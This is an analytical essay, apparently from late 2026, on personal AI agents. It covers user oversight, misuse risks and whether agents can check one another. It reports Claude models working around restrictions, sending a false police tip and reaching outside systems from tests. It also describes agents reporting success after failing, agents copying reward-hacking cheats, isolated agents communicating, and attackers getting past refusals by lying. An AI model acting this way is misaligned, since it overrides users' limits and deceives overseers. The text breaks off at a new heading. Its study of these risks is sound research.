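Blocking an AI agent's action doesn't always stop it from trying another way. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published an account of unintended actions that its Claude models had taken on real websites during tests and internal use. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026) reports that Anthropic calls most of them "persistence", meaning that Claude couldn't complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

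The models submitted forms they should not have, obtained data that normally costs a fee, and bypassed limits on their own tools. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, many of the cases began with unclear or impossible tasks. Some were mistakes. One model was told to stop before the final submission but sent the form several times because it expected another confirmation page.

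A personal agent will often get impossible tasks. If a man asks his agent for a doctor's appointment this week and there are none, the agent should tell him so. A persistent agent might get him one by reporting symptoms he doesn't have, such as chest pains. He would be pleased, and he might not learn what the agent had done until the doctor asked about the symptoms.

Anthropic says the actions had minimal real-world impact, and its report doesn't measure how often agents behave this way elsewhere. But the tendency may come partly from training. The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards* reports that Anthropic is fixing or removing training tasks that reward models for getting round restrictions. If it misses any, a more capable model will learn the same habit and be able to think of more ways to get round restrictions.

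Detection was slow. In the best-known case, a model sent an invented tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on 18 July. *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The site had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it.

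### What a laboratory can see and a user can't

Anthropic took that long to notice even with far better monitoring than any private user has. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that watches for a model trying to leave its test environment, blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Other programs search the records of past tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* gives an idea of the scale.

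Even so, Anthropic overlooked some incidents. In July it searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to outside systems. It later acknowledged that the search had missed a set of records. Staff found a fourth incident, from January, only in August, while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR. In these tests, models were accidentally connected to the internet after being told they were offline, so the incidents are weak evidence of how agents behave in people's homes. But they show that a serious event can go unnoticed in a company's own records for months.

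A user has the records of one agent and perhaps a few minutes to look at them. Suppose a fault appears once in every 10,000 tasks. A laboratory with 141,000 records would have about 14 examples to compare. A user who gave the agent ten tasks a day would encounter the fault about once in 2.7 years and would probably dismiss it as bad luck. They might not notice it at all, since some agents in Liu's cancellation tests reported success after failing.

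A supplier could search its users' records for them, but only if it can read those records, which private mode is meant to prevent. People who run their own agents may have nobody else checking the records, and nobody at all checks on an agent that keeps running after its owner has lost interest.

### When the user stops deciding

Command also requires a user who forms their own judgements. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations that could weaken this independence. After checking an AI classifier against human ratings, they used it on 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. They looked for the AI distorting the user's beliefs, and for the user handing over moral judgements, or decisions or actions that ought to express their own values.

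| What the conversation could distort | Severe cases |
|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases were much more common, at 1 in 50 to 1 in 70. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of these distortions, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

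The AI most often distorted beliefs through flattery, by confirming what the user already thought. It most often distorted actions by writing the user's messages for them, sometimes over a hundred exchanges and with instructions on when to press send. Some people later regretted sending these messages and wrote "it wasn't me".

Most of these users had asked for what they got, and they gave potentially harmful conversations more thumbs-up ratings than average. The ratings dropped below average once people seemed to have acted on the AI's advice or moral judgements, but people who had acted on false beliefs stayed satisfied. A supplier that trains its agent on immediate approval could therefore make the agent worse for its users while their ratings improve.

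These figures measure mainly the potential for harm. Sharma and colleagues found signs of actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of actions in 0.018 per cent. They consider these lower bounds because people may never return to say what happened. They could also see only one conversation at a time, whereas a personal extension talks to its user for years, so small effects could accumulate. It can also send the message itself, which removes the pause in which the user might reconsider.

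### Skills lost and gained

A user who relies on an agent may lose the ability to check it. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything. Better evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 per cent before AI was introduced to 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop.

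Beginners may never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The group with the assistant had not finished significantly faster. Within that group, people who asked the assistant to explain things scored higher than those who had it write the code.

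AI can also improve people's own abilities. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared physics lessons at Harvard with an AI tutor that covered the same material. Each of the 194 students tried both, on different topics, and they learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. However, their teachers had designed the tutor to take students through problems one step at a time, whereas most people want a personal agent to do the task for them.

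Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but is no less able to go where they want, because they have GPS. To stay in charge, a person needs the skills to know what they want and tell whether they are getting it. They could forget how to write a contract, as long as they could still tell if it gave away their house.

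An agent might even strengthen that kind of control. Kammerer imagines a professor who sincerely believes in racial equality but can't stop himself from judging black students' work more harshly. The professor installs software that hides the students' identities and points out racially loaded phrases in his replies. He puts less effort into being fair himself, but his conduct comes closer to his beliefs. The software helps because he chose its purpose on reflection and can switch it off.

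### Trusting and supervising the same thing

Supervision seems to conflict with the extended-mind view, in which Otto trusts his notebook automatically, because a good supervisor doubts what the agent reports. An agent is hardly part of a person's mind if she checks every statement it makes, but she has to check some of them to supervise it.

The conflict is less sharp than it looks, because people doubt their own memories too. Someone who automatically trusts their memory of where they left their keys may still check that they packed their passport before a flight. A user could likewise trust an agent's record of a friend's address but question its advice to sell a house. So some parts of an extension might belong to the user's mind while others remained more like an employee.

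In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Andy Clark compares present fears about AI with Plato's worry that writing would weaken memory, and argues that outside tools have always been part of human thinking. He cites research on the board game Go, where human players began making more original moves after superhuman programs appeared. He also accepts that AI tools can mislead, and wants people to become much better at judging what to trust and when.

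That is good advice when mistakes soon become apparent, as when a Go player misunderstands a program's move and loses games. But people learn when to trust something by finding out when it was wrong. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the defects were hidden, so participants couldn't learn this way. An agent whose advice is usually excellent and occasionally bad in ways that take years to appear would lead its user to trust it too much. An agent also carries out tasks, such as sending emails, so its user has to wonder what it has done, whereas Otto had to wonder only whether the notes in his notebook were accurate.

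### Testing whether command survives

People already direct experts who know more than they do. A patient can't perform an operation but can choose its purpose, refuse it or ask another surgeon. If being in charge means only having these powers, an agent's greater capability doesn't automatically end it. Critics such as Aguirre, who doubt that anyone could control something far smarter, would then need to show which of these powers would fail. Testers could measure some of these powers.

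The simplest test is whether the user can stop the agent from any device, by a route that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. An agent that takes 3,000 actions a day would take about six in the three minutes of Yue's messages. One that worked a hundred times as fast would take about 625. Testers should count how many actions the agent takes after an order to stop, and how many of those the user can reverse. The tests should include full inboxes and long jobs, since Yue's instruction worked on the small inbox.

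It is harder to test whether users notice what they would want to stop. Testers could, with users' consent, plant harmless errors in the work of users' own agents over several months, such as a payment to the wrong account that never goes through, a cancellation that didn't happen, or an invented detail in a letter. To be 95 per cent confident that users and their checking tools miss fewer than 1 in 100 errors, testers would need to plant about 300 independent ones, and users or their tools would have to catch them all. Many of the errors should be silent, because people catch visible failures fairly well.

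The trend across models would be more informative than any single result. If the same people caught as many planted errors with each stronger generation, they would be staying in charge, but if they caught fewer and remained just as confident, they would increasingly be in charge in name only. A superintelligent agent might recognize planted errors, so testers would have to hide them from the agent as well as from the user.

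Researchers could test judgement by having a random half of a group give up their agents for a month. They could then ask everyone to review important decisions from the previous year, using information from an independent source. If people without their agents rejected many decisions that the others still defended, the agents had probably been shaping what their users wanted.

For some work, no user will be able to judge the result, even afterwards. A superintelligent agent might recommend a company strategy or a medical treatment that is right for reasons no human could follow. The user could still set the agent's purpose, cap its spending, forbid irreversible steps and have AIs from other companies look for faults. These measures are worth having, but the user would depend on the other AIs to judge whether the recommendation was good.

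## Could users be stopped from doing catastrophic harm?

A user who stays fully in charge of a loyal, secure agent can still use it to hurt other people. Very few would want to kill on a large scale, but a very small share of a very large number can still be a lot of people. Suppose a billion people have superintelligent agents, one in a million of them is intent on mass harm, and each of those 1,000 people has a 1-in-1,000 chance of succeeding in any given year. The expected number of successful attacks a year is

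1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

If attacks succeed independently at an average rate of one a year, the chance of at least one success in a given year is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent. A policy that made each attacker ten times less likely to succeed would reduce that to about 10 per cent a year, but the chance over ten years would still be about 63 per cent. Keeping the ten-year chance near 10 per cent would require making each attacker a hundred times less likely to succeed.

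Nobody knows the real numbers in this calculation, but each policy is meant to lower one of them. Rationed access and identity checks lower the number of people who can use a dangerous capability. Policing and deterrence lower the share who try to misuse it. Refusals, controls on materials and better-defended targets lower an attacker's chance of success. Vaccines and backups mostly limit the damage.

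The calculation also assumes that we know an attacker's chance of success. On these figures, halving the number of would-be attackers would cut the yearly risk from 63 to 39 per cent. But if each attacker had a 1-in-10 chance, halving their number would cut the expected number of successful attacks from 100 to 50, and at least one would still be practically certain. This is why Bostrom expected little from reducing the number of malicious people. Attackers also copy one another, so a single new method or published model could raise everyone's chances at once.

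### What unskilled attackers have done so far

Nearly all the evidence comes from computer crime. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills got into more than 600 firewalls, the devices that guard the edge of a company's network, in more than 55 countries. According to *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, the attacker was one person or a small group using at least two commercial AI services. The owners had left the firewalls' login pages open to the internet, protected only by weak passwords, and AWS saw no sign that the attacker had exploited a flaw in the firewalls themselves. The attacker mostly failed against well-defended networks and moved on, because they couldn't adapt when the AI's plan didn't work.

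Another amateur used coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI to break into at least 14 companies. SlashGear's *AI Let An Amateur Hacker Breach 14 Companies With Incredibly Simple Prompts* describes more than 1,000 sessions full of typos and vague requests. The agents raised objections only ten times, and he got past them by lying about his purpose. He also revealed his real name to Claude when he asked it to tidy up his CV. There is no evidence that he made any money.

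South Korean police say they caught seven people who had stolen 8.2 million records from about 90 organizations. The group demanded about $272,000 from 38 of its victims, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations*. Cybernews' *High risk, no reward* reports that it received $226. The alleged ringleader had worked in security testing, but police say his heavy use of AI from August greatly expanded the operation.

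More capable tools then became freely available. In July 2026 a developer published ARTEX, a program in which AI agents probe a network for weaknesses, and criminals were using it by August. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* (2026) reports that some intruders went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew ARTEX in October, but copies continued to spread. The FBI's warning mentions more than 2,250 organizations connected to one backup service, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* (2026) says this figure counts attempted sign-ins, not confirmed breaches.

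Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* (2026) reports the NCSC's view that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and gained no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked, but worked faster, more cheaply and more persistently. So far, AI seems to have increased the number of victims per attacker more than the harm done to each victim.

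None of these attacks was a catastrophe, but they are a poor guide to what someone trying to cause one could do. Most of these attackers apparently wanted money, and an extortionist has a reason to leave the victim able to pay. Careless criminals are also overrepresented in the known cases. AWS could study the firewall attacker because the attacker had left their plans on a public server, and researchers got the amateur's files because he had hidden his tools on a hacked machine whose owner knew the researchers.

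### A test on a hardened network

The firewall attacker failed when its plan needed changing, but the newest models can change a plan on their own. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results from Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke in without human help, although nobody had deliberately built in a way to do so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

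The median cost was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes models that received only a goal, then formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier simulated networks. In April, its best reported result was a model's success against a small, weakly defended network.

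Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking.
- A set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords.
- The network had automated protection, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- One group of Windows protections was off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
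- The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guide could improve the models' results. Peter Haigh, a senior technologist at the NCSC, said the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. He thinks it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own. But he warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization or evade a good security team. An outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, supports this caution. The model found serious flaws in a range of systems but did not successfully attack fully hardened ones.

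An ordinary user of Astra can't repeat AISI's test, because AISI arranged to test the model without the public version's safeguards. Those safeguards matter because OpenAI said before Astra's release that it couldn't rule out that the model's hacking ability was "Critical". A model meets that threshold if, for example, it can carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Cost would deter few people, since $10,000 would pay for about 60 runs at the median price. Haigh expects open-weight models with similar hacking skills to appear during 2027. Anyone with such a model could remove its safeguards at home.

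### Would defenders have more computing power?

Zuckerberg's answer to misuse is that defenders will be stronger than criminals. In its August essay, Meta predicts that defenders will have more computing power and so get more intelligence out of the same models.

Defenders will almost certainly have more computing power in total than attackers, since no criminal gang has as much as Microsoft or Amazon. But defenders have to spread it over everything they protect. Suppose they have 100 times an attacker's computing power and divide it equally among 1,000 systems. Each system then gets a tenth of what the attacker can direct at it. Defenders do better when many of the systems share the same software, because one repair then covers them all.

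Spending on information security did not stop a series of attacks on South Korean banks. Three of the victims had together spent about $92 million on it the year before. According to The Korea Times' *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (2026), the attackers looked for easier ways in, such as systems used by contractors and loan agents. They took information about more than 67,000 people from seven financial firms. Officials saw no sign that the attackers had obtained data they could use directly to make payments, so the banks' spending may have protected the most important data.

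Computing power also lets people find software flaws much faster than they fix them. The French technology site Clubic reported that by mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws for the year, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded flaws, a share that has barely changed. If that share stays the same while the total doubles, the number of exploited flaws also doubles.

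Some defenders are keeping up. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026. Two British government pilot schemes have used AI to help find and fix over 1,000 flaws in public systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

Anthropic's public ledger of flaws found by its AI looks much worse. Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that a critical review by VulnCheck had counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 per cent were marked as fixed. Some of the reports may be recent, and maintainers may have fixed flaws without anyone updating the ledger, but the gap is still too large to dismiss. Many maintainers are volunteers, and even after they release a fix, the people running the software have to install it.

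Zuckerberg expects superintelligence to eventually make most of the world's code verifiably secure, meaning that a mathematical proof would rule out whole classes of flaw. This could help enormously, but it would not have protected the 600 firewalls, because their owners had used weak passwords and left login pages exposed. A second login check would have stopped much of that campaign and required almost no computing power. Meta's claim is probably right about the total resources on each side, but those totals are a poor guide to how safe a local clinic or waterworks is when nobody has updated its systems.

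### Why biology is different

Defences against disease are slower than defences against cyberattacks because they are physical. A software update can reach millions of computers within hours, but scientists have to develop a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture it and deliver it. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months, and an outbreak that doubled every five days would grow about a million-fold in 100 days if nothing slowed it. Buterin's cleaner indoor air would work against many diseases, but only in buildings that already had the equipment. The harm is also harder to reverse, because a company can restore its files from a backup after an attack, but a society that lost a large part of its population could not undo the loss by improving its defences.

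Zuckerberg urges humility about this risk because it has few precedents. He writes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this has rarely become a significant problem, perhaps because it pays less than hacking. This is decent evidence that few people try, but weaker evidence about what would happen if everyone who wanted to try had expert help, because in the past most people with the motive presumably lacked the skill.

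It is uncertain how much AI helps such people, and studies have produced conflicting results. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), OpenAI's o3 model correctly answered 43.8 per cent of difficult questions about laboratory problems, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), beginners solving biology problems at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI models as with only the internet.

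Laboratory work gave a different result. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do harmless practical tasks using the internet, either with or without AI models. About four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) completed the core set of tasks, compared with about five (6.6 per cent) in the other group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The researchers' best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the data were also consistent with a slight disadvantage or more than double the success rate.

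These studies suggest that in 2025 the hard part for a beginner was practical skill, which a chatbot couldn't easily supply. That barrier may not last. The participants used models from mid-2025, which are far weaker than those of December 2026, and they had to describe their problems to the model. An agent in a pair of glasses could watch its user work and correct mistakes as they happened, and a superintelligent agent would be better at noticing what a beginner didn't know to ask. But the study put people in a laboratory with the materials ready, whereas an attacker would have to obtain them without attracting attention.

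On 5 December 2026 Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, said the service was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks", including rogue actors using AI to develop chemical or biological weapons. CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports no specific case from the speech, so it is stronger evidence of official concern than of what attackers can do.

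### Comparing the brakes

Five kinds of safeguard could stop a malicious user. They depend on different people, so a change that removes one may leave others in place. In the table, private mode means that the supplier still runs the model but can't read what the user does with it. Users of open-weight models are assumed to run them on their own computers.

| Brake | What it mainly lowers | In private mode | With an open-weight model |
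|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | Chance of success | Still work | The user can remove them |
| Account monitoring | Chance of success | Mostly lost | Lost |
| Identity checks | Number of people with access | Still work | Lost |
| Control of materials | Chance of success, mainly in biology | Still works | Still works |
| Hardening of targets | Chance of success and amount of damage | Still works | Still works |

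OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get around its hacking safeguards, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59 per cent of the time. The true figure could be lower if the model refused the same person every time, or higher if the attacker learned from each refusal.

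Monitoring makes refusals much more useful, because ten suspicious attempts from one account are easier to notice than one. OpenAI watches higher-risk accounts across conversations and refuses them a broader range of requests. Private mode would take away most of this protection. An automatic check that runs inside the encrypted machine, like the one Anthropic is working on, could restore some of it. But if the check's findings never left that machine, nobody outside could investigate a false alarm or spot several users working together.

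Identity checks show who a user is without exposing what they ask, so they fit private mode well. Anthropic already vets organizations before giving them its less restricted model. But identity checks are vulnerable to theft. The amateur who broke into 14 companies used a copy of Claude stolen from a Czech developer. Amazon has seen attackers steal access keys for AI models and use them to pay for stealing more keys. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* (2026) reports that another campaign used live deepfakes to get past identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges. Checks therefore need to continue after sign-up.

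Releasing a model's weights openly removes every safeguard that depends on a supplier. In September 2026, RUSI's *Responding to the Risks of Open-Weight AI Models* noted that most documented criminal use had so far involved closed models. This may be changing. Two months later, the FBI reported that Chinese models were the most common on the attacker-controlled copies of ARTEX it had analysed, especially a family from DeepSeek, which publishes open-weight models. The attackers liked them because they were capable, cheap and didn't appear to refuse when the user presented the work as a security test. A developer could leave dangerous biology out of an open model's training, but a determined user might add some of it back.

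Controlling materials works regardless of which model the attacker has. Zuckerberg supports it because he expects physical components to be easier to regulate than knowledge, and he largely agrees with Bostrom and with Hendrycks and colleagues on this point. Nearly every seller has to take part, because an attacker needs only one who doesn't ask questions. Controlling materials also doesn't prevent hacking, which requires only a computer. Hardening is the only measure in the table that still applies to hacking with an open-weight model, and it is slowest in the places that need it most.

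Several imperfect brakes can still work well together. Suppose that refusals, monitoring and identity checks each stop half of all attacks, that control of materials stops nine in ten, and that they work independently. The share that gets through is

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/80

If the opening example's one expected attack a year assumes none of these brakes, adding them would reduce that to one every 80 years. With an open-weight model, only control of materials would remain, and the expected rate would be one every ten years. The 80-year estimate is too optimistic because real brakes aren't fully independent. Careful people who get past one are more likely to get past the others, which is a reason to add different kinds of brakes instead of several versions of the same one.

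These figures support different policies for different capabilities. A supplier could offer private mode with a model that refuses dangerous biology requests and still have several safeguards. Publishing a model with expert biological skills would be much harder to justify until control of materials and physical defences were strong enough to prevent catastrophic harm on their own. The case is more mixed for hacking skills, because small organizations need the same models to defend themselves and can recover from most attacks.

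### Evidence that would favour each side

A few years without a biological attack would not show that the risk is low. If none happens in ten years, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 a year, at 95 per cent confidence, because that rate would produce ten years without an attack about 5 per cent of the time. A rate of 0.3 means a 26 per cent chance of an attack each year. This calculation also assumes that the risk stays constant, while models are improving. Zuckerberg's plan to adjust if harmful examples appear suits hacking, where small incidents come first, much better than biology.

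Laboratory trials would be more informative. Researchers could repeat the 2025 study with current models, more participants and, if possible, agents that can watch the work. If beginners with the best agents still did no better than those with a search engine, the case for restricting biological help would be much weaker. If they completed the tasks several times as often, publishing such a model would be hard to defend. Governments could also place disguised test orders for controlled materials and count how many sellers filled them. A near-zero rate across countries would support Zuckerberg's preference for controlling materials over controlling knowledge.

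The arrival of Astra-level open-weight models will be a natural test for hacking. Zuckerberg's view would gain support if, a year after such models appeared, the share of flaws fixed had risen sharply and serious attacks were still rare, including at small hospitals and waterworks. The case for rationed access would be stronger if attackers with little skill began shutting down well-defended networks, or if AI kept finding flaws far faster than maintainers could repair them. AISI could help by repeating its test with safeguards on, the attack starting outside the network, and a security team trying to stop it.

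## Would many people's agents keep one another in check?

Meta's main safeguard against a dangerous agent is everyone else's agents. For this to work, three conditions have to hold:

1. The agents are roughly equal in strength, so nobody can overpower the rest.
2. They are independent, so one fault or hidden loyalty doesn't affect them all at once.
3. No agent can gain a decisive advantage by striking first.

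Experiments have tested parts of the first two, but the third rests almost entirely on theory.

### Unequal bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which AI agents traded belongings for the company's employees. Each of the 69 volunteers received $100 and told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy. Their agents then haggled on Slack, the company's chat service, without checking with anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and one bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already had. This supports Krier's expectation that agents can make small bargains easy to strike.

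Anthropic ran three more markets at the same time, with simulated deals. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest. The volunteers didn't know this.

In the mixed markets, people with Opus made about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was $20.05, so the weaker agent cost people about an eighth of the price. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

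The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, volunteers rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Asking an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference, so users probably couldn't have made up for a weak model with tougher instructions.

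The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, and Opus may have found better opportunities as well as bargained better. But the result is a problem for the idea that users will quickly leave an agent that serves them badly. They first have to find out that it does, and Haiku's users had no way to see what Opus would have got for the same bike.

But a stronger model doesn't always win. In Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, an agent buys one product from a seller's agent, and its score is the share of the possible gains it keeps for its user. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a price of $100 scores 0, $80 scores 0.5 and $60 scores 1. The four models that played the buyer closed nearly every deal but scored close to zero.

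The seller's agent always ran on Gemini 3 Flash at a medium reasoning setting, and even a buyer's agent running the same model at a high setting did badly against it. The seller's agent also always made the first offer, at a price above the buyer's limit, and this position may have mattered more than the model.

Training can also narrow the gap between models. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) argues that the agreeableness that makes a model a pleasant assistant also makes it easy to exploit in negotiations. After practice, a small model with 4 billion parameters negotiated about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 models in the kinds of bargaining it had trained on. A cheap agent might negotiate on equal terms with an expensive one, at least until the owners of larger models train theirs the same way.

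Agents can also gain an advantage by being faster. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents ordered from restaurants and hired contractors. The agents chose the first offer they received 60–100 per cent of the time and almost never chose the third, so businesses gained far more by answering quickly than by offering a better deal. Some of the weaker models also fell for fake awards and reviews that the strongest mostly ignored. Newer models may compare offers more carefully. If they don't, a business could win customers simply by paying for faster computers.

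### Auctioning computing power

Meta plans to offer a free version to billions of people and sell extra computing power through a "dynamic auction mechanism". Meta says the auction will keep prices as low as possible and direct the capacity to whatever people "collectively find most valuable". Daly objects that auctions direct capacity to whoever pays the most. He argues that the wealthy will get more intelligence if it is scarce enough to auction, and that there will be nothing to auction if it becomes abundant.

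Daly is right that a bid reflects money as well as need. Organizations have a further advantage because they can reuse what they buy. Suppose a landlord with 200 flats spends $10,000, or $50 a flat, on computing power to find the best legal argument for keeping tenants' deposits. A single tenant would have to spend the whole $10,000 to prepare equally well, though 200 tenants could match the landlord for $50 each if they pooled their money.

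How much this matters depends on how much the extra computing power improves the result. Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, point out that a richer user can have more agents as well as better ones, and can try several approaches to a problem at once. But they note that the gains can shrink sharply when the agents are very alike, and that a cheap tier may be good enough for most everyday tasks. It doesn't matter to someone planning dinner that a neighbour has a better agent, but it matters to someone negotiating a salary if the employer has one, because the employer's gain is their loss.

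*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses one proposed remedy, in which agents deal only with agents of similar ability. That could work for selling a bike to a stranger, but it wouldn't help the tenant, who has only one landlord and can't look for another whose agent is weaker. Courts could instead give both sides the same computing budget for a case, although they would struggle to check what each side had prepared beforehand.

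The balance of power fails when one party becomes stronger than all the others together. Ordinary inequality would not by itself cause this. If one person's agent earned 7 per cent a year on their savings and another's earned 5, the first person would take about 37 years to become twice as rich as the second. Governments could respond in that time with taxes or public services. Auctions would contribute to a failure mainly if a few buyers could keep using computing power to make money and spending that money on more computing power.

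### When agents share a model

Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 per cent chance of betraying its user in a crisis. If they fail independently, about ten will betray their users, and the rest can raise the alarm. If all 1,000 run on the same model and share the same fault, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fails and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number of failures is the same, but in the second case there may be no agent left to raise the alarm.

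The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long argued for widely distributed AI, similarly objects that a balance of power among a system's users is not a balance of power over the system itself, as Shimabukuro (2026) reports. For example, if the buyer and seller of a house use agents from the same supplier, and the supplier takes a commission on completed sales, both agents may push for a quick deal, leaving neither user with anyone to warn them that the price is wrong.

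Zuckerberg accepts part of this. He writes that the balance would be stronger if several leading labs made models with different values that could check one another. But he also wants Meta to supply billions of people with agents, and the more of them choose Muse, the fewer will have an agent that could catch Muse's mistakes.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence on how bad behaviour spreads among agents that share a model. It reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an honest agent could report the fault or submit correct code anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also read their teammates' submissions.

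The table shows how often agents cheated. The rows come from three experiments that used the same model.

| What the agent could see | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the automated check had accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that saw them still cheated. Each cheat showed them a method that worked, and seeing that the check had accepted it seems to have acted as permission.

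Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one persistent cheater in each network. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But when the agents moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

Some of the results suggest that agents can check one another. When honest agents in the networks posted warnings, cheating reached 12 per cent after three rounds, compared with 30 per cent when they stayed silent. In a separate experiment, 20 per cent of agents cheated after a warning if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, compared with 82 per cent if the system had already accepted it.

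Models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. A mixture of models might therefore stop a bad habit from spreading, but this is still a guess, because all the agents in Vaid's networks ran on one OpenAI model. In another study that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no one company's models are reliably more honest than the others.

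Unlike Vaid's teams, which worked for the same employer and could read one another's code, personal agents would serve different people. They would therefore have less to copy and more reason to object. But they would still meet in shared marketplaces and read the same reviews, where they could easily see a trick that worked.

Agents might also cooperate when nobody wants them to. METR (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had managed to communicate with one another when they were supposed to be isolated. If rival users' agents did the same, they could agree on an outcome that suited themselves or their suppliers, and each user would see only what looked like a hard-fought compromise.

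### Who gains by striking first

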